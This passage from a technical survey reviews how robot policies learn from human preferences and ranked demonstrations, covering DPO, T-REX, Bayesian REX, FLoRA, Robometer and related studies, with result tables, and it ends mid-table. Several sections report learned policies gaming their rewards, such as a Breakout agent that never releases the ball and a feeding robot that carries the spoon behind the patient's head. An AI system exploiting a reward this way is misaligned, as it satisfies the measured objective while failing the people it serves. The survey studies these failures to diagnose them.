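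Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training, avoids learning $g$ separately. Solving the last formula for $g$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the observation. This term cancels when both actions follow the same observation, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(a_1\succ a_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid o)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid o)}$$

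The usual cross-entropy loss can now train the policy directly, without a reward network or reinforcement learning.

The sum resembles the one in Residual Reward Models, but the comparisons affect it differently. Residual Reward Models predict a person's choice from the base reward and the correction together, so an answer that the base reward already predicts changes the correction little. DPO predicts the choice from the correction alone. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and DPO gives every answer a probability of 50%, so even an answer that agrees with the demonstrations strengthens the demonstrated behaviour further.

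In preference tuning, the demonstrations also continue to influence the policy. With unlimited accurate comparisons, $g$ would match the teacher's reward, but the policy would still train on $g$ plus the base. In a Residual Reward Model, the total reward could match the teacher's reward. The continued influence of the demonstrations is useful if they contain good habits that the comparisons never cover, but harmful if they contain bad ones.

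An action the demonstration policy almost never takes is particularly hard to introduce. If its probability is one in a million and $\beta=1$, its base reward is 13.8 points below that of a near-certain action. If its probability is zero, no finite correction can make the policy choose it. Preference tuning therefore works better for choosing among movements the robot already makes than for teaching it a new one.

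### Robot studies of preference tuning

DPO needs two actions taken after the same observation, which are hard to collect on a physical robot. Once an arm has knocked over a cup, it can't return to exactly the same situation and try a different action. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by labelling individual actions as good or bad.

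The labels come from a human operator who watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The program marks the ten steps before each takeover as bad and the operator's corrections as good. It scores each action by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the same ratio as in DPO, and trains the policy to raise this score for good actions and lower it for bad ones. Good actions receive more weight when their prediction errors are larger, and bad actions receive more weight when the policy is close to repeating them.

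The physical task was to fit a square piece onto a stick. The researchers trained OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on 100 demonstrations, then collected 20 runs with human takeovers. The table gives success rates over 20 trials in each condition. DAgger imitates the operator's corrections without learning from the failures. TPO, another preference-tuning method, compares whole trajectories.

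| Method | Original setting | Stick moved | New background | New stick colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| DAgger | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| TPO | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

With 20 trials, the rise from 65% to 85% in the original setting is only four extra successes. But the method also had the highest success rate in the other three conditions, so chance is a less likely explanation. Imitating the corrections with DAgger didn't improve on the original policy in any condition, which suggests that the failures themselves were useful.

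In simulation, average success over four tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%. Ordinary DPO reached only 37%, but the researchers created the bad actions it was trained on by adding random noise to the policy's predictions. Robots rarely fail in that way, so this is a weak test of DPO with real comparisons.

The study shows that human feedback can improve a demonstration-trained policy while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. It doesn't isolate the value of comparisons, because a takeover provides more information than a comparison does. A takeover shows roughly when the robot went wrong and what to do instead. It also requires an operator who can control the arm, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Before each new round, the latest policy becomes the reference that training stays close to, so small changes can accumulate and eventually take the robot far from the original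 demonstrations.

Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) use DPO without human judgements in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They draw the path of a recorded movement on the camera image and treat the matching action as preferred. The rejected action comes from another recording in the same training batch. This trains the model to base its actions on the image, since the same action can be right for one image and wrong for another. A final stage of imitation training transfers what the model has learned to images without drawn paths.

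On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 76.3% to 79.4%. The preferences here only extract more information from existing demonstrations. They can't correct a habit the demonstrators shared, because the demonstrated action is always preferred.

More recent work has tried to stop preference tuning from lowering its loss without improving the policy. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected actions, so training can reduce it by making the rejected action much less likely without making the preferred action more likely. *FlowPRO* (2026) reports reward hacking when it applies DPO to policies that generate continuous movements, and adds an explicit penalty to keep the new policy close to the previous one. Its loss also uses ordinary demonstrations alongside the preference pairs, unlike the two-stage reward training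 described earlier.

*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) tested this algorithm on four tasks with real two-armed robots, using three rounds of tuning and 300 trials per task (100 for each of three training seeds). The algorithm outperformed a method that learned from the same good and bad examples by labelling them as improved or unimproved, which suggests that directly contrasting the actions uses the data better. The larger number of trials makes this comparison more reliable than the 20-trial insertion experiment. But because both methods started from the same preference data, the test doesn't show whether collecting that data was a better use of time than improving the robot by hand.

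## Learning from ranked imperfect demonstrations

The methods in the previous section treat demonstrations as a rough guide to good behaviour. If all the demonstrations are clumsy, a reward inferred from them alone tends to favour clumsiness and gives the robot no reason to do better. Ranking the demonstrations from worst to best can avoid this. A reward fitted to the ranking reflects what makes one run better than another, so it can give a higher score to behaviour that improves on the best demonstration.

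### Three clumsy pushes

Suppose an operator makes three pushes that leave the block 18, 14 and 10 centimetres from its target, and ranks them in that order from worst to best. For simplicity, assume the reward scores a whole run by a single feature.

Without the ranking, inverse reinforcement learning could infer a reward for leaving the block about 14 centimetres short, or even a reward of zero for every behaviour. The ranking rules out both, because the first scores the middle push highest and the second scores all three pushes equally.

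A penalty of 0.5 points per centimetre of remaining distance fits the ranking. The pushes score −9, −7 and −5, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the operator's ordering a probability of 88% for each neighbouring pair and 98% for the best and worst pushes. A push that reaches the target, which the operator never managed, would score 0, so training on this reward favours pushes that end closer to the target than the operator's did.

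But the operator may also have moved the gripper faster in the better pushes. A reward of 0.4 points for each centimetre per second of gripper speed then fits just as well.

| Run | Distance left (cm) | Gripper speed (cm/s) | Distance reward | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst push | 18 | 5 | −9 | 2 |
| Middle push | 14 | 10 | −7 | 4 |
| Best push | 10 | 15 | −5 | 6 |
| Complete push (not demonstrated) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
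| Waving in the air (not demonstrated) | 20 | 50 | −10 | 20 |

Both rewards give the same gaps between the three demonstrated pushes, so their losses are identical. But a robot trained on the speed reward would wave its gripper and ignore the block. Ranking one run of waving below the others is enough to resolve this ambiguity, whereas some ambiguities remain even with unlimited comparisons.

Even with the right feature, the ranking doesn't guarantee improvement. A reward that rises until the block is 10 centimetres away and then stays level also fits all three pushes. Experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network continues the trend.

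### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX. T-REX repeatedly picks two ranked runs, cuts a segment of equal length from each, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked run as better. It uses these labels to train a network to score single states, with the usual cross-entropy loss. It then trains a policy on the learned reward without further human feedback.

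Twelve runs form only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network, but they yield thousands of pairs of segments. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, a segment of the best run in which the gripper is still approaching the block is labeled better than a segment of the worst run in which the gripper is already pushing it.

The main experiments involved no human judgement. The demonstrations came from a learning program at successive stages of its training on the ground-truth reward, and were ranked by the same reward. The table shows how far three simulated robots travelled, in the simulator's units, when T-REX was given only the worst demonstrations and when it was given a larger set that included better ones.

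| Robot | Ranked runs | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Two-legged runner | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| One-legged hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Four-legged walker | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Four-legged walker | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Using T-REX, the hopper learned from nine poor runs to travel close to the best achievable distance. The four-legged walker learned from 40 runs but travelled much less far than the best of those runs, and its learned reward tracked the true reward less closely than the hopper's did. T-REX outperformed two methods that imitate the demonstrator in six of eight settings.

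These robots trained on the learned reward plus the benchmark's standard penalty for effort, so T-REX still relied on a small hand-written term. The penalty alone didn't make them move forward. A reward for forward speed would have made them do so, and an engineer could have written it in one line, so the tasks test extrapolation but don't show that it's needed.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 ranked runs per game. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored zero in the eighth, a maze game with several objectives. These figures come from the best of three training seeds, so they overstate the method's typical performance. An earlier method combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training. Its demonstrations were far better, but T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games on which both were tested.

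In another test, six online workers watched and judged each pair of Atari runs. The majority agreed with the true ranking on 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed in the racing game Enduro, where agreement was lowest, but succeeded in Beam Rider with only 63% agreement, so the workers' accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the hopper task, T-REX tolerated having up to about 15% of pairs deliberately put in the wrong order.

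The demonstrations in that test still came from a program. When Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice human players, they ranked the recordings by game score. T-REX beat the best human run in three of five games.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and similar ones are hard to rank. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) therefore introduced D-REX, a method that produces the ranking automatically. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. It then runs the policy with different amounts of noise, for example by replacing a quarter, half or all of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

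D-REX requires the original demonstrations to be better than random behaviour, and more noise to make them worse. In nine simulated tasks, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine, with no human labels. In every game except Pong, it also outscored training with a reward of 1 point for every step the game lasted. That is a useful control because many of these games reward a player for staying alive, but it is a very weak substitute for a reward designed by an engineer. In the hopper task, a standard imitation method did better than D-REX.

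The paper also gives a condition under which a learned reward is certain to produce a policy better than the demonstrations:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the average demonstration falls short of the best possible policy in true expected return. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the new policy and the best one in any feature's total, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the largest reward error is 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 2, so the demonstrations must fall more than 2 points short. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to surpass than a good one. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because that requires knowing the ground-truth reward.

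If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each random comparison halves the set of possible weights on average, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of it. Rankings are less efficient because the 66 pairs among 12 ranked runs all follow from the 11 pairs of adjacent runs, and comparisons made by people or generated with noise are not random.

Even when a program can rank the runs, people are still needed where the demonstrator is consistently wrong. Suppose the operator drags the table along with the block in every demonstration. D-REX would rank runs with more random jerks of the arm lower, and those runs would move the table less, so it would learn that moving the table is good. A person could instead rank a weaker push that leaves the table alone above the others. If the table moved equally often at every noise level, D-REX would learn neither to reward nor to penalize the movement,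 which is harmless only if the owner doesn't care whether the table moves.

### How much worse, and a table-tennis robot

A ranking, like a perfect teacher's labels, doesn't show how much better one run is than another. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) shows how this affects D-REX. If three runs have different amounts of noise and the reward totals of the cleanest and noisiest are held fixed, the loss is smallest when the middle run's total is exactly halfway between them, whether that run contained 50% noise or 1%.

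Their method estimates the size of the differences. It infers a first reward from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, scores the noisy runs with it, and fits an S-shaped curve to those scores:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}} + y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the amount of noise, and the other four numbers set the curve's height, slope and position. A second reward network then learns to give each run the total that the curve predicts. In simulation, policies trained on this reward scored about 76% to 110% higher than D-REX policies on the three robots from the T-REX experiments. For both methods, however, the researchers learned five rewards and trained on the one that best matched the ground truth, a choice a real user couldn't make.

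They also tried the method on a physical Sawyer arm. They guided the arm by hand through five weak topspin strikes in table tennis, and the program then generated noisy versions of the strikes and learned a reward. The resulting policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball accelerated downwards 14% more. The 40% increase in topspin given in the paper's summary may be the same measurement after subtracting gravity.

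These averages cover only ten successful strikes. The policy succeeded 75% of the time, against 20% for a policy trained on the first inferred reward, but all five demonstrations had cleared the net. The robot hit harder than its teacher but missed more often. No person ranked anything in this experiment. Two cameras already tracked the ball, so an engineer could have rewarded its speed and drop directly, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with such a reward.

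### Keeping a range of possible rewards

T-REX settles on one reward, even when the ranking fits several. *Bayesian REX*, the method that Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced, keeps many. It trains a network to turn each state into a list of features, fixes that network, and then samples the weights $w$ on the features according to how well they explain the ranking:

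$$P(w \mid \text{ranking}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{\text{pairs}} \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\text{better})}}{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\text{better})}+e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\text{worse})}}$$

$\Phi$ is the sum of the features over a run, and $\beta$ sets how much to trust the ranking. This resembles the belief in DemPref, except that the program learns the features instead of taking them from a researcher's list. Because the feature totals never change, testing new weights takes little computation. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, while ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which must train a policy for each candidate reward, would need over ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

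In 100 random grid worlds with four features, Brown and colleagues measured policy loss, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible. When the demonstrations were 20 random walks ranked by the ground-truth reward, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.006, compared with 3.078 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on the same runs.

The older method is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it assumes that its demonstrations are nearly optimal and doesn't use the ranking. A variant given labels for good and bad runs reduced the loss to 0.843 at best. With 20 optimal demonstrations, the older method reached 0.009. The more informative finding is that 20 correctly ranked random walks were about as useful as 20 unranked optimal demonstrations. But when only optimal demonstrations were available, and the program generated the worse runs by acting randomly, Bayesian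 REX did worse than the older method, with a loss of 0.034.

The range of rewards can also expose reward hacking. In Breakout, a game of hitting a ball at bricks, a policy that never releases the ball scores nothing but lasts for thousands of steps. The table shows what the sampled rewards predict for this policy and two others, first with the original 12 ranked runs and then with two more. The researchers took one of the added runs from each of the last two policies. Only 5% of the sampled rewards predict a value below the low estimate.

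| Policy | True score | Mean prediction | Low estimate | Mean, two runs added | Low estimate, two runs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |

At first, the mean prediction ranked the policy that does nothing above the ordinary player. The low estimate for doing nothing was a warning sign, but there was a much stronger warning sign for a policy that was in fact excellent, because no demonstration had hit the upper bricks. The spread of the estimates showed which behaviour to ask about, and two judgements were enough to correct both predictions. This warning sign is not reliable, however, because in the game Seaquest even the low estimate for doing nothing was high until the researchers added a ranked run of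 that policy.

### When a feature merely accompanies quality

The Breakout case illustrates the main objection to learning from rankings, which is that the network can learn to reward something that merely accompanies good behaviour, such as lasting a long time. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how serious this problem is in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using 52,326 comparisons per task. The runs came from expert policies with varying amounts of added noise, and the ground-truth reward supplied the labels.

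| Simulated task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted comparisons almost perfectly, yet the robots trained on them did badly. Each learned reward gave the bad policy a higher total than it gave a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, so the failure wasn't due to poor training.

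In the feeding task, nearly every recorded run approached the patient's mouth from the front. From that side, moving the spoon backwards brought it closer to the mouth, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the two positions instead of a smaller distance. The robot therefore carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, and the reaching robot improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Some rewards with over 99% accuracy on unseen comparisons also failed, so that accuracy was little use as a warning.

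People made all the comparisons in these experiments before the robot started training. Tien and colleagues suggest more varied data and repeated questions as remedies. The feeding failure shows why, because anyone who watched the robot's first attempts would rank the run with the spoon behind the head last. Asking for comparisons during training gives up the convenience of T-REX, which needs no new ones once the policy starts to train, and makes the method similar to the reward repair of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. A base reward is another partial remedy. If an engineer sets it to minus the distance from spoon to mouth, that rules out one harmful interpretation of the data, although a learned correction could still bring it back.

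*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tries to solve the problem with runs that have already been recorded. In three of its six small grid worlds, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples when the robot moves and calms when it stops. Good runs end at the goal with calm water, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the robot can get by stopping anywhere. The program picks the run whose place in the ranking would be most informative about the reward, then collects comparisons until it finds that place. Each newly placed run gets a label comparing it with every run already ranked.

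With the same number of questions, this method gave a higher average score than ordinary comparisons on all six tasks and roughly doubled it on two. The statistical evidence is modest, with only five training seeds, and the simulated labeller made few mistakes. An early wrong answer could put a run in the wrong place and spread the error to many labels. The method also needs at least one recorded run in which the water calms away from the goal, and such runs were rare in the feeding task.

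### Comparisons in a general reward model

By 2026, researchers were applying the idea to reward models meant to work for many robots and tasks. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate how far a robot has progressed through a task, given a video and the instruction. The training set contains over a million runs from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and many failed attempts.

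In a successful run, each frame's position can serve as its progress label, so frame 40 of 100 counts as 40% progress. This doesn't work for a failed run, because the robot may carry a marker almost to its holder and then drop it. Failed runs can still be used in comparisons, since a failed attempt is worse than a successful one whatever its exact progress. The program generates the comparisons without human annotators. It pairs successes with failures. It also pairs videos of different tasks, where the one matching the instruction ranks higher, and pairs a video with a copy that partly runs backwards.

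T-REX predicts the better run from summed rewards, while Robometer uses one output to estimate progress and another to pick the better video. The comparisons therefore affect Robometer's reward only through the layers that both outputs share. To measure this effect, Liang and colleagues trained the model with and without comparisons and tested both versions on 976 runs recorded at three universities, none of them in the training data.

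| Training | Progress rises steadily in successful runs | Agreement with true ranking | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The agreement score runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, these values would mean the model orders about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The first column hardly changes, so testing on successful runs alone would not have shown the benefit. Comparisons helped even without failed runs in the training data, and adding failed runs helped further.

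On a physical arm, Robometer supplied the reward for fine-tuning an existing vision-language-action model. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. With RoboReward, another reward model trained on progress scores, success reached 55%. On a two-stage task, success was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

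These robot tests compare whole reward models that differ in more than their use of comparisons. Liang and colleagues trained policies with and without the comparison term only in two simulated tasks, where the policies trained with it learned faster. They also didn't test a hand-written reward on the physical arm, though one would be hard to write from camera images.

Robometer can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effects become visible, and it may miss rare kinds of failure. Its comparisons also cover only how much of the task the robot completed. All successful demonstrations of a task receive the same final score, so a gentle push never ranks above a rough one in training.

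## Changing how a working robot does its task

Owners often care whether a robot pushes a block gently or roughly, even when the block reaches its target either way. They may also want a robot to move more slowly, approach from the right or keep further from people. In these cases the robot already does the right task and only has to change how it does it.

Changing how a working robot does its task differs from repairing a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. If the base reward encourages the arm to move the table, the comparisons have to outweigh it, and a method that stays too close to the base reward will fail. When the arm already pushes well, the comparisons only have to select among good pushes, and a method fails if it changes the reward so much that the arm stops pushing.

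### How new comparisons can erase an old reward

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of failure on a simulated arm that closes a drawer. Their base reward was a neural network that had already learned the task from 5,000 comparisons. They then collected 200 more from a scripted teacher that preferred the arm to work from the right side. When they retrained the whole network on the new comparisons, it gave high rewards only in a narrow region. A robot trained on this reward avoided the left side but might push the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

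This happens because the loss covers only the new comparisons, as it does when demonstration rewards are fine-tuned. The same network weights, more than 130,000 of them, determine the reward in every state, so an adjustment that lowers the reward on the left of the drawer can also change it in states that none of the 200 pairs contain. The teacher judged by the sum of the original reward and the new preference, so its labels favoured closing the drawer. But if both clips in a pair show the drawer closing equally well, the label provides no information about that part of the task.

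Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned network stopped learning, whereas this one learns the new preference and loses the old task.

### A small change inside a frozen network

FLoRA keeps the old weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones, using low-rank adaptation, a technique best known from language models. Each adapted layer of the reward network computes

$$h = \psi_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\psi_B\psi_A x$$

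where $x$ is the layer's input and $\psi_0$ contains the frozen weights. The matrix $\psi_A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $\psi_B$ expands them to the size of the layer's output. Only these two matrices learn from the new comparisons. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 frozen weights, but with $r = 16$ the addition has only 8,192. Because $\psi_B$ starts at zero, the reward is at first exactly the old one. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition.

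Residual Reward Models also keep the base fixed, but they add the correction to the finished reward. FLoRA adds it inside the network, so its effect can depend on what the network already computes. Suppose one unit outputs $\max(0, p)$, where $p$ is progress in closing the drawer, and the update changes this to $\max(0, p - l)$, where $l$ measures how far left the arm is. When $l = 1$, the output falls from 2 to 1 if $p = 2$, but stays at 0 if $p = 0$. Adding $-l$ to the finished reward would lower the reward by 1 in both cases. FLoRA can therefore easily learn a penalty that applies only while the arm makes progress. A separate correction could learn the same rule, but it would have to learn for itself how the penalty depends on progress.

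The disadvantage is that the task reward can change even though the weights are frozen. The addition can cancel something that an earlier layer computed, and the effect spreads through all later layers. With a separate correction, an engineer can see how much the base and the correction each contribute at every step. Marta and colleagues didn't compare FLoRA with a separate correction, so it is unknown whether changing the inside of the network works better.

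### Results in simulation

The experiments compared FLoRA with SURF, co-training and retraining the whole network. SURF creates extra training labels from the reward model's confident predictions, and co-training retrains the network on the old and new comparisons together. About 10% of the scripted teacher's labels were wrong. The table shows average returns on the drawer task over five training seeds. The style score penalises time spent on the left, so the best possible score is zero.

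| New comparisons | Score | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Original task | 3,576 | 3,506 | 2,432 | 2,971 |
| 200 | Style | −94 | −126 | −29 | −18 |
| 400 | Original task | 4,622 | 4,203 | 3,663 | 3,412 |
| 400 | Style | −3.9 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −10.7 |

Marta and colleagues report that FLoRA's combined original and style reward on this task was on average 19.46% higher than the baselines'. Adding the two scores at 200 comparisons gives almost the same gain, with FLoRA at 3,482 and the baselines averaging 2,912. Nearly all of this gain comes from the original task, whose scores are in the thousands. FLoRA's style score was worse than those of co-training and full retraining, and its combined score was only 3% above SURF's.

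The other tasks show a similar pattern. The researchers tested six tasks, each with two different numbers of comparisons, ranging from 20 for a running robot to 400 for the arm. FLoRA had the best original-task score in eight of the 12 settings and tied for best in another, but it had the best style score in only two. Full retraining had the worst original-task score in 11. The evidence that FLoRA preserves the original task is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learns a new style quickly. Combining FLoRA with SURF improved SURF's original-task score in every setting.

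These experiments tested whether a reward could be reused, since according to the appendix every policy started untrained. They also didn't test an engineered reward on its own. The style preference for the arm was a one-line penalty for being on the left, and for the walking and running robots it was a bonus for body or head height. An engineer could have added either line to the benchmark's own reward without collecting any comparisons.

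### When manner affects success

Marta and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to two physical robots. After 100 comparisons, Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, had to follow a person while staying on one side. After 200, a Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly. A scripted teacher answered these comparisons too. The researchers say they saw no difference when they answered the comparisons themselves, but they give no figures. They report results from 20 episodes per method for Spot and six for the arm.

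| Test | Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Came within 0.5 m of its target position | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Spot | Near-collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Spot | Average final distance from target | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |
| Franka | Distance the drawer moved | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Franka | Average speed of the gripper | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

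With the drawer, how the robot moves can't be separated from whether it does the task. Closing the drawer slowly is a matter of manner only if it still closes, and no method closed it fully. The researchers attribute this to a spring mechanism that the simulation reproduced poorly, but a real spring may also resist a gentle push. An arm that never touches the drawer can move slowly, so a good speed score means little without a good closing score. If every clip shows the drawer closing, comparisons also can't reveal how many failures the owner would accept in return for gentler movement.

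The same issue arises with Spot. SURF succeeded in two more episodes than FLoRA, but the robot's built-in collision avoidance had to intervene in eight episodes with SURF and only two with FLoRA. Most owners would probably prefer FLoRA here, depending on how they weigh a near-collision against a failure to keep up.

### Keeping the task and the preference separate

A single summed reward settles such trade-offs before training starts. *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2023) leaves them open by treating the base reward and the human preference as separate objectives. The method first trains an optimal policy on the base reward. People then compare pairs of trajectories, and a reward model learns from their answers. The method produces Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective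 without doing worse on the other. The comparisons came from real people, and the resulting policy controlled a robot moving among pedestrians.

In an invented example of what human comparisons add, four policies for a delivery robot each receive one score for the task and another for how comfortable people find them.

| Policy | Task | Comfort | Task + 0.1 × comfort | Task + comfort | Task + 3 × comfort |
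|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 12 | 16 |
| Moderate | 9 | 6 | 9.6 | 15 | 27 |
| Slow and distant | 5 | 8 | 5.8 | 13 | 29 |
| Slow and close | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 | 19 |

The slow and close policy is worse than the moderate one on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose it. Each of the other three policies is best under one of the weightings, so a hospital and a warehouse could use the same two rewards and choose different policies.

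In a Residual Reward Model, by contrast, the comparisons train a correction to the total reward, so they determine both which behaviour is preferred and how much that preference counts against the task. This is convenient if the labellers weigh preference and task as the owner would. If they judge only whether the robot looks comfortable, the correction will push the total reward towards comfort alone. With separate objectives, the owner can still give the task more weight afterwards.

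Marta (2025) argues in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* that most human goals don't fit into a single reward value, and that most robot tasks already have a predefined measure of success. But once someone fixes the weight between that measure and human preferences, the two objectives become a single summed reward again. Keeping them separate is worth the extra training only if the right weight is unknown or likely to change.

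A choice between clips also doesn't show whether the person cared about the robot's speed or its distance from people. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add a written explanation. A language model matches the explanation to features such as these, and the program finds the moments in the preferred clip where the matched feature was highest or lowest. Training then fits the choice and also raises or lowers the reward at those moments. The designers have to list the features in advance, and once they have a formula for distance, they could also let the user set its weight directly.

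### Choosing a gait for a four-legged robot

Language can also narrow the options before anyone compares them. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) wanted a four-legged robot to move in ways that look happy, scared or playful. Their reward has five adjustable parameters: a target speed, a target body pitch and one number for each of three gaits. They trained a single policy on random combinations of these parameters, so it can change its behaviour without retraining.

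The user describes a behaviour, and the language model GPT-4 proposes several sets of parameters, guided by examples that an expert wrote. The robot runs with each set, and the user ranks the results. Ranking four candidates gives six pairs, and, as in T-REX, the program cuts the runs into segments to get more training data. It then searches for the five numbers that best fit the ranking under the Bradley-Terry model, and the robot runs with those.

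In simulation, an expert chose the correct parameters for five emotions and a scripted teacher ranked the candidates. The mean squared error in the learned parameters was 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the candidates were random and 0.821 when the language model chose the parameters without comparisons. (The paper puts the reductions at 53% and 62%, but these errors imply 51% and 73%.)

Eleven people who had not taught the robot then judged videos of the resulting behaviours and preferred the combined method 75.83% of the time. They rated its match to the intended emotion at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.44 for random candidates and 4.33 for the language model alone.

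In a smaller study of the whole process, five participants each described two behaviours and ranked four candidates per method on the robot, which took about 20 minutes in all. They preferred the combined method to its rivals 76.67% of the time (23 of 30 pairings). Ranking four examples also worked better than asking for changes in words. A rival method that let participants watch the language model's first attempt and request changes scored 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the combined method.

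The study provides direct evidence that people can use comparisons to improve a machine-written proposal, but it doesn't show that they needed comparisons to do so. Clark and colleagues argue that gaits are hard to request in words because most people don't know the difference between pacing and trotting. A control panel with two sliders, a choice of three gaits and a preview would not require that vocabulary either, but no group in the study tried one.

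### Setting the trade-off directly

Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, gave the operator of a four-legged robot this kind of direct control. The operator sets weights for following commands accurately, keeping the body stable and saving energy. The weights add up to 1, and a single policy takes them as an input. Its reward is

$$u = w_{\text{track}}\,r_{\text{track}} + w_{\text{stab}}\,r_{\text{stab}} + w_{\text{eff}}\,r_{\text{eff}} + r_{\text{prior}}$$

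The last term contains engineered rules for viable walking, such as lifting the feet for long enough and using all four legs about equally. The operator can't change this term, which makes it a practical way to separate task from manner, because no setting can save energy by switching off these rules. In simulation, the robot fell in 6% of difficult trials with this design, and in up to 21.8% when the researchers removed the fixed term or made it adjustable.

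In this paper, a "preference" is a set of weights, and nobody compares clips. Of the 100 settings tested in simulation, 67 produced results that no other setting beat on all three objectives. Raising a weight usually improved its objective, with an average rank correlation of 0.843. However, Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can't find every reasonable compromise. If the moderate delivery policy in the earlier example scored 7 for the task and 4 for comfort, no other policy would beat it on both, but no choice of weights would select it.

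They also tested the policy on a Unitree Go2 robot, with five trials per condition. The table covers the trials in which every setting received the same recorded commands.

| Main priority | Average position error | Energy per metre | Peak body tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
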